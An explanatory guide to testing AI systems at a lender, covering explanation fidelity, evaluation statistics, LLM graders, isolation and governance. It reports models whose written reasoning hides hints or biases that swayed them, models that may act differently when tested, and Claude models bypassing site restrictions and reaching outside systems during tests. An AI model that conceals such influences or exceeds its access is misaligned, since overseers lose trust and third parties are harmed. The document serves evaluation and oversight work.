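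When inputs are related, an explanation may also credit one with an effect that belongs partly to another. This can happen with income and credit history if people with low incomes also tend to have short credit histories. Explanations can also change when the model is retrained. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) examines this by training a credit-card default model 100 times, changing only the random starting point, and comparing how SHAP ranks the inputs. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) found LIME explanations less stable than SHAP ones, and their stability on German credit data also depended on the type of model. An unstable explanation may still be accurate, since two versions of a model may actually rely on different inputs. But applicants will find it hard to act on reasons that change with each retraining.

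### Testing an explanation's fidelity

Fidelity, or faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did. One test replaces the factors an explanation names and checks whether the model's estimate changes much. Another keeps only the named factors, replaces everything else, and checks whether the decision stays the same. A third uses the explanation to predict how the estimate will respond to various changes, and averages the squared errors.

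Any two of these tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. The ranking from a single test can also reverse if the tester chooses different changes. In the lender's example, compare the SHAP result (17 points for income, 13 for debts) with an alternative that gives 24 and 20. When the lender replaces either factor alone, the alternative is exactly right and SHAP is 7 points out. When the lender replaces both, SHAP is exactly right and the alternative is 14 points out. SHAP therefore has the lower average squared error over all three changes (33 against 65), but the alternative has the lower average over the two single changes (0 against 49).

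Shanklin and colleagues conclude that testers should choose a test that suits what the explanation claims and what people use it for. They apply this to a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for refusal notices. The procedure names the factors with the largest Shapley contributions. Shanklin and colleagues find that the setting justifies some of the procedure's choices but does not determine others. As with measures of bias, the lender should make its choices before it sees the results.

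Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tested explanation tools from seven companies, along with open-source ones, on credit models built from real US consumer data. For declined applicants, they improved the factors each tool named and measured how far the predicted risk fell. They did the same with randomly chosen factors and with factors closely correlated with the named ones. Some tools clearly beat both comparisons, while others did no better than random choice. The gap between the best and worst tools was wider for complex models.

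The random comparison is useful because nobody knows the "true" explanation of a complex model's decision. It can expose a useless tool, but the researchers acknowledge that it can't prove a good one has found the most important factors. In complex models, the better tools often gave different results for individual inputs, such as mortgage payments 30, 60 or 90 days late, but mostly gave similar results once the researchers grouped these under "mortgage delinquency". That broader reason may be enough for a refusal letter.

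### A refusal blamed on income

Suppose the lender tells the declined applicant in the table that income was decisive. To check this, the lender first reconstructs the decision and confirms that the £18,000 on record is the applicant's yearly income, because an explanation can accurately describe how the model reached its decision and still rest on wrong data.

Next, the lender replaces only the income with the reference figure of £30,000. The estimated risk falls from 50% to 26%, so the applicant would have got the loan, and the claim passes this one test. But replacing only the debts also brings the risk below the cut-off, to 30%, so the low income would not have led to a refusal without the debts. The lender should therefore write that the applicant's income was too low for their existing debts. In the US, where notices must give the principal reasons accurately, leaving out the debts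 could also be a legal problem.

The lender should also find the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, because £30,000 may be far more than the applicant needed. If £23,000 would have been enough, that figure is more useful.

The lender can't tell from one case whether its letters are generally right, so it repeats the test on 400 refusals that it blamed mainly on income. Suppose replacing the income lowers the estimated risk by 15 points on average, replacing a random other factor lowers it by 3, and replacing the factor most closely correlated with income lowers it by 9. If the 6-point difference between income and the correlated factor has a standard error of 1 point, the explanations pass. If replacing the correlated factor had also lowered the risk by 15 points, the lender would have no good reason to single out income. The lender should rerun this test whenever it retrains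 the model or changes how it chooses reasons.

### Does written reasoning give the real causes?

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether this reasoning shows how the model reached its answer, researchers add something to the prompt that changes the answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions it.

In 2025, Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions to test whether models' reasoning acknowledged the hints they used. When hints changed their answers, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the experiment to 12 models whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another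 said that it came from a stolen answer key. If a model switched to the suggested answer, Young counted it as influenced and had another language model judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

The hints changed 10,276 answers, or 29% of those given with a hint. The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, and the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Model size made little difference, but the kind of hint mattered a lot. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor's hint 53.9%, and a claim that the model had chosen the answer before only 35.5%.

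These rates depend heavily on the judge. A second method, which searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor hint, it gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%, probably because it accepted any mention of the professor, whereas the first judge checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this experiment, nearly twice its earlier result. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a looser standard of acknowledgement. A lender that tracks such a rate over time should therefore keep the hints and the judge the same.

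People who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and none of its answers. If the lender's chatbot hides its reasoning from customers, testers should check the reasoning and the visible reply separately.

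In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models approve or reject 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Another model suggested details that might affect the decision, such as religion or a formal writing style, and produced two versions of each application that differed only in that detail. The researchers looked for details that changed approval rates but that the models cited as a reason in at most 30% of the decisions that changed.

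Five of the seven models favoured women by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points, usually without mentioning gender, and two favoured formally written applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a reason to refuse one version and as acceptable in the other. An employee who read only one of these explanations would have had no reason to doubt it.

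To check their method, the researchers instructed a model to apply certain biases, either openly or in secret. The method found 85% of the secret biases and never flagged an open one as secret. It can only find details that a person or model proposes for testing, and it can also flag legitimate factors that the reasoning omits.

Some evidence also favours written reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes testing for this by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. A model that gives the same answer whatever the reasoning contains probably didn't use it. But even reasoning that a model uses can be incomplete. A model might need to write out a debt calculation to get it right and still be swayed by the applicant's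 religion without mentioning it.

The lender can therefore use written reasoning as a source of clues, but shouldn't put it in a refusal letter without checking it. In the paired-prompt test for bias, 40 of 1,000 recommendations changed with the applicant's name, and the lender can extend that test by reading the reasoning in those 40 cases. It can also ask the model what change to the application would have reversed its decision, make that change, and see whether the decision reverses. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses this test of faithfulness. The models in these experiments varied widely and date from early 2026 or before, so the lender should test the model it uses.

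### Testing whether readers understand

A faithful explanation is of little use to an applicant who can't follow it. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* notes that US refusal notices must name the factors behind a decision but don't have to explain how or why they counted. A letter that gives "income" as the reason could meet that rule without telling the applicant whether their income was too low, too irregular or not properly documented.

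The lender tests its letters on people like its applicants, including some who read English as a second language and some who find reading difficult. Each person reads a letter and then explains, without help, why the lender refused, what the applicant could change, and how to ask for a review. The lender writes the acceptable answers beforehand. It shouldn't just ask whether the letter is clear, because people can find a letter clear and still misunderstand it.

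If 84 of 100 readers answer everything correctly, the margin of error is about seven points, so the true figure could be below the pass mark of 80%. The lender should also look at the mistakes. If most of those who fail believe they can't appeal, adding one sentence might solve the problem.

Staff who review refusals need a harder test, because they have to notice when an explanation is wrong. The lender could give each reviewer 20 cases and plant a false reason in five of them, such as "low income" for someone whose income had no effect on the estimate. If reviewers accept most of the false reasons, the explanations reassure them without helping them check anything. The lender should also count how many correct reasons the reviewers reject, since a reviewer who rejected every reason would catch all five false ones.

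### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A transparency test can also cover whole companies and run for years. Since 2023, researchers from Stanford and other universities have used the Foundation Model Transparency Index to score developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point, on subjects such as training data, energy use, risk tests and how people use the model.

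*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on whether their disclosures satisfy a set of indicators. Two researchers independently judged each company on each indicator. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then had a chance to respond, and their clarifications and new disclosures raised scores by an average of 9.7 points.

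| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The sharp rise and fall in these averages don't reliably measure changes in transparency, because the method changed each time. In 2023, the researchers collected information that was already public. In 2024, they used the same indicators but asked companies to submit reports. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, largely because they were asked. In 2025, the researchers replaced 55 indicators, kept only nine unchanged and made several stricter. They also scored a different set of companies and had to compile six of the 13 reports themselves.

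So the 17-point fall doesn't measure how much less open the industry became. There are better signs of a decline. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. A lender that revises its own documentation checklist can keep its scores comparable by scoring the same documents with both the old and new lists.

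A more basic objection is that the index gives points for disclosing information without verifying that it is true. If a company publishes its energy use, the researchers check that the figure answers the indicator, but they don't measure the energy. A company can earn the same point for describing a poor practice as for describing a good one. In 2025, a company could usually earn a point even by explaining that a contract prohibited it from disclosing the information.

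This objection is right about what the score means, but disclosure still has some value because outsiders can check only the claims a company makes. Some indicators also require the code and prompts others need to repeat a company's tests. The total score is less useful to the lender, because disclosing an organisation chart counts as much as disclosing whether test questions appeared in the model's training data. No company adequately disclosed the latter in 2025. When choosing a chatbot supplier, the lender should look up the indicators it cares about, such as a public log of model changes, and then test the claims it can.

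### How much to disclose

Companies often have good reasons not to publish everything. If the lender published its full scoring formula, competitors could copy it and applicants could adjust their answers to get past the cut-off. The risk of gaming depends on the factor. An applicant who learns that lower debts would help and pays some off has become a better customer, and the lender can confirm this with the credit bureau. But if applicants learn that "home repairs" scores better than "holiday", they can just tick a different box. The lender should be open about the factors it can verify and reconsider whether its model should use the others.

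Privacy can also limit disclosure. The lender can't reconstruct decisions without keeping applicants' financial records, so it needs to set a date for deleting them and log who looks at them. If it explains a refusal by comparing the applicant with an approved one, it should use an invented or averaged profile, because a real one could reveal another customer's finances.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason for refusing to be tested than for refusing to publish information. A tester can change the income on an application and rerun the model without seeing its code or parameters, and a supplier can show an auditor confidential documents without publishing them. The results of the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index also suggest that companies could often disclose more than they do. One company declined to take part because it considered this type of transparency inappropriate for companies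 that sell to other businesses, yet the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. IBM's score of 95 out of 100 doesn't prove that every company could disclose as much without harm, but a supplier that refuses should have to explain what harm a particular disclosure would do.

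## How does an organisation know its test results are sound?

Suppose the lender's chatbot answers 90% of its test questions correctly in March and 88% in June. The chatbot may have become worse, but it's also possible that the June questions were harder, the answer key is out of date, or the drop is due to chance. Quality assurance gives the lender a way to tell these explanations apart and makes sure that somebody acts on the result.

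### From a written requirement to a release decision

A test result depends on a chain of earlier choices, so the lender should record each one. For one of the chatbot's tasks, the records might look like this:

| Step | What the lender records |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Customers who ask how to challenge a refusal get the correct route and deadline |
| Measure | Share of test questions for which the answer gives both correctly |
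| Pass mark | 87%, with the whole margin of error above it |
| Held-back data | 1,000 questions that nobody uses while adjusting the chatbot |
| Versions | The language model, system prompt, test questions and answer key |
| Run | Every question, answer, grade and setting |
| Review | What a second person found on reading a sample of the answers |
| Decision | Who released or blocked the chatbot, and why |
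| Retest | Results for the old and repaired versions side by side |

A system can score well on a measure without meeting the requirement behind it. A chatbot that ended every reply with the route and deadline would score 100% on a check for those details, even if it ignored everything else the customer asked. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators in *Best Practice* (2026) to define what they will and won't measure before they run any tests. *Statement 26*, part of the Australian Government's technical standard, recommends tracing test cases back to requirements, which also reveals any requirements that no test covers.

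As with the bias measures, the lender sets the pass mark before it sees the results. The International Network considers preregistration best practice, where evaluators approve the experiments and a draft of the report before they start working on the model. The pass mark also has to allow for chance. If the chatbot gets 90% of 1,000 questions right, its true score is likely to be between about 88% and 92%, and it passes. With 200 questions, the range is about 85% to 93%, so the same score isn't enough.

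The lender needs held-back questions because developers fit a chatbot to whatever they test it on. If they tried 20 system prompts on 200 questions, and every version had a true accuracy of 90%, the best would score about 94% on average, assuming that the versions got different questions wrong. On new questions, it would score about 90%. The International Network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final result, but calls these percentages a rule of thumb. If the lender held back 1,000 questions, this split would require at least 2,300 more for tuning, though a few hundred would probably be enough.

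The loan model needs a different kind of held-back data, the "out-of-time" sample described in the International Actuarial Association's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence Models or Systems* (2025). This is the most recent period of data, kept out of training. The lender could train its model on loans from 2021 to 2023 and test it on loans from 2024. If it held back random loans from all four years instead, the test would be too easy, because the model would already have learned from other loans made in the same economic conditions.

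Actuaries are also used to models whose outputs involve chance, and the association suggests that they apply their existing standards for testing such models to AI. It calls for tests at the edges of the data, where a model had few examples to learn from, and a log of what changed in each version and why. The paper is educational and not binding. It lists the AUC among its metrics for explainability, but the AUC measures the share of pairs that a model ranks correctly and doesn't explain anything about a decision.

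The log of each run should have enough detail for someone else to repeat it. Besides the answers and grades, the International Network wants evaluators to record the supplier, the version of the test code, and whether the run was for debugging or the final result. If runs aren't labelled as debugging or final, a team could run the test five times and report the best score.

The reviewer checks the test as well as the chatbot. *Statement 27* requires people to verify that tests are correct, consistent and complete. One easy check is to run the test on a copy of the chatbot with a deliberate fault, such as the wrong deadline in its instructions. If the copy still scores 90%, the test isn't catching wrong deadlines.

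Rerunning only the failed questions after a repair can make the repair look more effective than it was. Suppose the chatbot failed 100 questions, and 60 of them are questions it gets right half the time. About 30 of those would pass on the next run even without a repair. A similar number that had passed by luck would now fail, but a rerun of only the failed questions leaves them out. The lender should therefore run the old and repaired versions on the whole set. It should also add new questions on the same subject, in case the developers fixed only the wordings that failed.

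### How many test questions are enough?

Developers long compared language models by single scores with no margin of error, although Meta's report on its Llama 3 models was an exception. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set out the statistics that much later work builds on. Miller, who works at Anthropic, borrowed most of the methods from other sciences. The main idea is to treat test questions as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions, so that a score has a standard error, as a survey result does. In an invented comparison of two models, one scores higher on two of three tests, but chance could plausibly explain both leads. The other model's lead on the third test is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

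To plan a test, the lender has to decide which errors it can accept. Suppose it wants to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 88%. It accepts a 5% chance of an alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level), and it wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of that size (the power). If it writes fresh questions for every run, each run needs this many:

n = 7.85 × [0.90 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.12] ÷ 0.02² ≈ 3,800

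The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which comes from the two error rates. The bracketed term in the formula is the chance variation in the two scores, and 0.02 is the fall in score that the test should detect. Detecting a fall half that size would take roughly four times as many questions.

The lender needs far fewer if it asks the same questions both times, because the difficulty of the questions then cancels out. Only questions whose result changes carry any information. If 5% of results change, with 3.5% going from right to wrong and 1.5% from wrong to right, the number is:

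n = 7.85 × 0.05 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 980

The lender should check the 5% assumption against its own records. If 12% of results changed, it would need about 2,350 questions. With only 200, it would notice the fall about one time in four if it reused the questions, and one time in ten if it wrote new ones. A small test that finds "no significant change" is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed.

Asking each question several times helps a little because it averages out the randomness in the answers. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten cuts the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Even unlimited repetition would only reduce it to about 6.6, because the lender would still have just 198 questions. Miller advises against turning down the model's randomness setting to steady the scores, because that changes the behaviour being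 tested.

These calculations assume that the questions are independent. Many tests ask several questions about one text, and a model that misreads the text may get all of them wrong. On one reading test, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the same effect in maths problems written as variants of a template. The score on a 100-problem test typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw of problems to another when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates with ten variants each.

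The usual correction for such groups is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of questions per group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, so with ten variants per template the design effect is 7.7, and the 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones. That estimate comes from one small maths model. The lender's ρ will differ, but the lender can estimate it from earlier runs. On a programming benchmark, Qiu used results from ten earlier systems to predict the design effect for a typical new system, and the predictions were within 3% for most designs.

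Small tests need a better formula for the margin of error, even when the questions are independent. If the chatbot gets 20 out of 20 questions right, the simple formula gives 100% with no margin of error. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show in simulations that the simple margins are too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. At 100 questions, intervals that should contain the true accuracy 95% of the time contained it 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a standard alternative that gives 84% to 100% for the chatbot's perfect score.

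The margin of error also depends on what the lender wants to know. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises a February 2026 publication on statistical models, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all similar questions. The lender's loan model always gives the same estimate for the same application. Its accuracy on a fixed set of old loans therefore has no random error, so any change in it means the model or software has changed. The margin of error applies only when the lender draws conclusions about other loans. NIST's statistical models also estimate how difficult each question is, which can help find faulty ones. If every strong model fails the same question, the answer key may be wrong.

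### Twenty measures and a false alarm most months

The lender checks many measures each month, including approval rates, missing data and drift in several inputs. If it checks 20 independent measures at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Over a year it should expect 12 false alarms, and staff who investigate that many may start to ignore real ones. In practice, many measures move together, so the chance is lower than 64%, but one unlucky month can set off several alarms at once.

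The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% equally among the 20 measures and raise an alarm on any one of them only at the 0.25% level. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm just below 5%. It also makes each test less sensitive, so the lender would need about 1,870 reused questions instead of 980 to detect the chatbot's two-point fall with the same power.

The lender could instead confirm each alarm with a second test on new data. A measure that has not changed fails both tests only 0.25% of the time, so this gives the same protection against false alarms, and the lender pays for extra data only after an alarm. The second test has to use new data because rerunning the same questions could reproduce the same chance result. Requiring both tests to fail also makes it easier to miss a real fall. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting the fall, both will detect it only 64% of the time.

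The lender can also choose in advance a few measures that can each stop a release on their own. With three such measures, the chance of a false alarm is 14%. An alarm on any of the other 17 would only prompt somebody to look at the data. The lender should ignore differences that are too small to matter, even if they are statistically significant. It seems best to apply strict correction to routine measures but respond immediately to anything that could do serious harm, such as every applicant's debts reading zero, even if this causes some false alarms.

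### How a repeated test loses its value

A test that worked well in its first year can become misleading, even if nobody changes a question.

Test questions can leak into a model's training data. The lender sends its questions to the chatbot's supplier in every test run, and if the supplier trains on customers' messages, the next version may have learned the answers. Suppose 30% of the questions have leaked and the chatbot now always gets them right, while its accuracy on everything else has fallen from 90% to 86%. Its test score is 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 86%, or 90.2%, so the score does not show the fall. The lender's contract should forbid the supplier from training on its messages, and the International Network recommends keeping questions or answers private. NIST has also started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation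 Program to Benchmark Performance*.

Developers can make a test less reliable without seeing its questions. If they release a new version only when its score goes up, they will gradually select versions that happen to suit those 1,000 questions. This tunes the model to the held-back set, though more slowly than using the set for tuning directly. The lender can limit this by allowing few runs on the held-back set and telling developers only whether a version passed and which kinds of question it failed.

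A test may stop matching real use. If a lender wrote its questions when it offered only car loans, they don't cover customers who now ask about home repairs. The right answers can change too. When the lender shortens the deadline for a review from 30 days to 14, a chatbot that still says 30 will pass the old test, and one that correctly says 14 will fail. Someone should recheck the answer key whenever the lender changes its rules. A test can also become too easy. If every candidate model scores 99%, the test can still catch a serious fault but can't help the lender choose between models.

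Models may also behave differently when something in the input suggests they are being tested. The International Network warns that a model's output may not show this, so evaluators can't rule it out by reading the answers, and nobody has a settled way to measure it. The lender can reduce the problem by building its questions from real customer messages, with personal details removed. It should also have staff grade a sample of live conversations, because a gap between live and test results is a warning sign whatever its cause.

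### A fixed core and a rotating part

These problems call for new questions, but the lender needs old ones to compare runs easily. It can use both by keeping a core of 1,000 questions and adding 500 new ones each quarter from recent customer messages. The lender can then use the core to check whether the chatbot has changed since the last run, and the new questions to check whether the core results still accurately reflect its performance.

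Suppose the chatbot scores 90% on the core and 84% on the new questions. The standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points, so a six-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The lender can investigate by running last year's version, which also scored 90% on the core, on the new questions. If the old version also gets 84%, the new questions are harder, perhaps because customers now ask harder things. If it gets 90%, the current version has become worse at real questions, and leaked questions or tuning have kept its core score up. If the supplier has withdrawn the old version, the lender can use another model with a fixed version as the reference.

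The new questions should come from many different conversations. If the lender wrote ten variants of each of 50 messages, and the variants were as closely related as Qiu's, the resulting 500 questions would provide about as much information as 65 independent ones.

The core questions also need to be replaced gradually. The lender might replace 200 of them each year, testing the same version of the chatbot on both the retired and the new questions. If the chatbot scores 92% on the retired questions and 88% on the new ones, the replacement alone will lower the core score by 0.8 points. The lender can then allow for that drop and avoid mistaking it for a decline in the chatbot's performance. Developers can use the retired questions for tuning.

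For the loan model, newly finished loans are the rotating part of the test set. The lender should still keep a fixed core of old loans, because rerunning the model on them reveals an accidental software change within minutes.

### When another model does the grading

Grading 1,500 free-text answers by hand every quarter is slow, so many testers use a language model as the grader. The model can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. To measure both kinds of mistake, the lender has people grade a sample of the same answers.

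Suppose the grader accepts 95% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. If the chatbot's true accuracy is 90%, the grader agrees with people 92.5% of the time, which sounds good. But a useless grader that accepted everything would agree with them 90% of the time. The lender should therefore report the two rates separately. It can also use them to correct the score:

true accuracy = (graded accuracy + rejection rate for wrong answers − 1) ÷ (acceptance rate for correct answers + rejection rate for wrong answers − 1)

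In this example the grader reports 88.5%, and the formula gives (0.885 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.90.

The grader's mistakes also make the changes the lender is looking for appear smaller. A fall from 90% to 88% appears as one from 88.5% to 87.2%, so the lender would need about 9,900 fresh questions per run to detect it, instead of 3,800. Improving the grader may therefore take less work than lengthening the test.

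The correction adds its own uncertainty. If people grade 300 randomly chosen answers, only about 30 will be wrong, so the 70% rejection rate has a margin of about 16 points either way. Adding wrong answers that people identified in earlier runs would narrow this margin, provided they resemble the current ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to build intervals that include uncertainty from both the test and the human-graded sample, and notes that most reports give neither.

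People also make mistakes in grading. The International Actuarial Association recommends written labelling guidelines, several people labelling the same cases independently, and regular reviews of the process. If two trained employees agree on only 90% of the chatbot's answers, the lender should clarify its grading rules before concluding that the grader is at fault.

A grader that was accurate for one version of the chatbot may not be for the next. Suppose a new version has a true accuracy of 88%, down from 90%, but its wrong answers are longer and more persuasive, so the grader rejects only 50% of them. The graded score rises from 88.5% to 89.6%, and the lender releases the worse version. Applying the old correction increases the error by raising the estimate to 91.7%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against sharing one calibration across models without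 justification, and notes that when two models are nearly equal, even a modest remaining bias can rank the worse one higher.

The lender should therefore have people grade a new sample whenever the chatbot, the grader or the grading instructions change. It should keep the grader on a fixed version and save its logs. When it replaces the grader, it can run the old and new ones on the same stored answers to see how much of any change in the score comes from the grader. For a simple fact such as the review deadline, ordinary software that looks for the correct number of days may be more reliable than either grader. The International Network also cautions that automatic grading can push evaluators towards testing whatever a machine can score easily. A grader can check a deadline much more easily than it can judge whether a letter would make sense to a worried customer.

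### Keeping tests away from real systems

Testing an agent can cause harm. If the lender tested its lending agent on live systems, the agent might leave credit searches on real people's files, send letters to customers or pay out money. The lender should test it with invented applicants, a copy of the credit bureau's service, and accounts with no real money.

The danger extends to tests unrelated to attacks or payments. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models acted in unintended ways on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In some cases, Claude submitted a sensitive form that it should not have. In others, it worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact but cut off live web access for its internal evaluations,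 as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The UK's AI Security Institute also stopped enabling internet access as standard in its cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), a Claude model had gone beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

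Testers also have to check that the isolation works. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the test environment to the open internet. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 records found three of the incidents. It missed a set of records that included the fourth, and Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million records.

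The lender can automate this check. Before each run, a script inside the test environment tries to reach an outside address, and the run starts only if the attempt fails. The lender should also record all network traffic so that it knows which runs had a connection. Isolation also protects the results, because an agent with internet access might look up the answers.

An isolated test is less realistic, however. The copy of the credit bureau's service may never time out or return a garbled record, as the real one does. After the agent passes in isolation, the lender can try it on a few real applications, with an employee approving each action before it takes effect.

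## Who does the testing, and what makes it a habit?

Every check described so far depends on somebody with the time to run it and the power to act on the result. The lender's analyst may notice that approvals for group B are falling, but if the only person who can delay the next release is a manager with a sales target, probably nobody will act on the finding.

### Six roles

| Role | What they can see | What they may prefer to overlook | Power over a release |
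|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Code, training data and failed experiments | Flaws in their own design | Can withhold a version but should not approve one |
| System owner, the manager answerable for the loan service | Costs, sales, complaints and staffing | Faults that are expensive to repair | Approves a release after validation, and can halt the service |
| Independent validator | The model, its data and the developer's tests | Faults in a version they passed last year | Can block a release |
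| Internal auditor | Records of who did what, and when | Gaps in procedures they helped to write | Reports to the board |
| Outside assessor | Whatever the lender agrees to show | Findings that could cost them the next contract | None, unless a law or contract grants it |
| Board | Summaries that other people write | Bad news about a strategy it chose | Can stop anything |

The developer should still test the model first, because nobody else can find and fix a fault as quickly. The validator then tests the model independently, for example by running it on newly finished loans. The auditor checks whether everyone did their job. The auditor might pick ten past releases and look for a validation report dated before each one.

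Loan officers and customers have no formal role in testing, but they often run into a fault before anyone else. An employee who handles appeals may notice within a week that the model keeps refusing loans to nurses who work through an agency. The lender needs a simple way for that employee to tell the validator directly.

Halting a live service should be easier than releasing a new version. Whoever is on duty should be able to halt automatic decisions on their own, but restarting them should require both the owner and the validator. If the alarm is false, the only harm from a one-day halt is the backlog of 230 applications calculated earlier. The lender should say in advance that it won't punish anyone for a reasonable false alarm.

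### Effective challenge

US bank supervisors popularised the term "effective challenge" for a critical review by people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them corrected. Reviewers need expertise, independence and standing in the organisation. A lawyer who has never studied statistics may not notice that the test data overlaps with the training data. A skilled statistician whose bonus depends on the launch date may notice and say nothing. A junior analyst may report the overlap in a memo that the system owner is free to ignore.

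The UK has similar principles for banks. According to the software vendor SureCloud, a team separate from the developers must validate important models, and the board must take responsibility for the risk. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that these principles predate the widespread use of generative AI and don't explicitly address all its risks.

One expert interviewed for *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) said that internal governance teams often know the business and the system better than outsiders do. The lender can reduce this problem and keep the testing independent by choosing a validator from outside the development team and giving them full access to the code and enough time to understand it. The validator should also build a test set from the raw loan records, because rerunning the developer's scripts on the developer's data would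 mostly reproduce the developer's mistakes.

A validator's track record gives some idea of whether they really challenge the developers' work. If one version in five needed changes, a validator who always noticed would approve 20 in a row only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012). Such a run could still mean that the developers are unusually careful. To find out, the lender can plant a fault in a copy of the model and see whether the validator catches it.

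The lender also has to decide what happens when the owner disagrees with a block. It could let the owner appeal to the board, which would record its reasons and set an expiry date for any exception. If the validator blocks four releases in a year and the board overrules three of them, either the validator is too strict or the board isn't taking the tests seriously. What happened after those three releases should help settle which.

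### From good intentions to routine

The lender first needs an inventory of its models, because it can't test a model it doesn't know it has. SureCloud calls unregistered AI use a "direct control gap". Each entry should give the model's version, supplier, purpose, risk tier and owner, and the dates of its last and next tests. The lender can look for missing entries by checking its payments to software companies. It might discover that the marketing team has been using a language model to choose who receives loan offers, which affects who applies.

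The owner should be one person with a deputy, because a task given to a committee can easily end up with no one responsible for it. UK financial regulation holds senior managers personally accountable for parts of a firm's business, but Addleshaw Goddard notes that it does not prescribe such a responsibility for AI, so firms have to assign it themselves. Staff turnover is also a risk. In one public agency that Kim and colleagues studied, three successive teams had worked on the same system, and participants struggled to answer questions about its early stages. The lender should therefore review the inventory entry whenever an owner leaves.

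Testing also takes time, and the lender can estimate how much. These are guesses for the schedule set out earlier:

| Work | Days per year |
|---|---|
| Daily checks, 15 minutes each working day | 8 |
| Monthly checks, one day each | 12 |
| Quarterly tests, six days each | 24 |
| Yearly validation | 15 |
| Four unplanned events, four days each | 16 |
| **Total** | **75** |

The 75 days of testing are about a third of one full-time job. If the lender gives the work to an analyst who is already busy, the tests will probably be the first thing postponed. The lender should write those days into someone's job description and keep the testing budget separate from the development team's, so that the team can't spend it on a late project.

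Software can make routine testing less dependent on memory. The release tool can block any version without a current validation report. Exceeding a limit can also trigger a default action. For example, if nobody has explained an alarm within five working days, borderline applications could automatically go to staff. The owner would then have to decide to resume automatic processing, whereas with an ordinary alarm the model keeps running if nobody acts.

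People also have to be willing to report their own mistakes. An employee who enters the wrong cut-off and expects to be fired for it has a reason to correct it quietly, which leaves the lender unaware of the customers it wrongly refused. The lender can promise not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake reported promptly, while still treating concealment as misconduct. It should then expect more reports, and setting a target to reduce them would encourage staff to stay silent. If staff report 15 faults this year, up from 5 last year, while the faults that customers find first fall from 8 to 4, staff are probably catching a larger share of faults.

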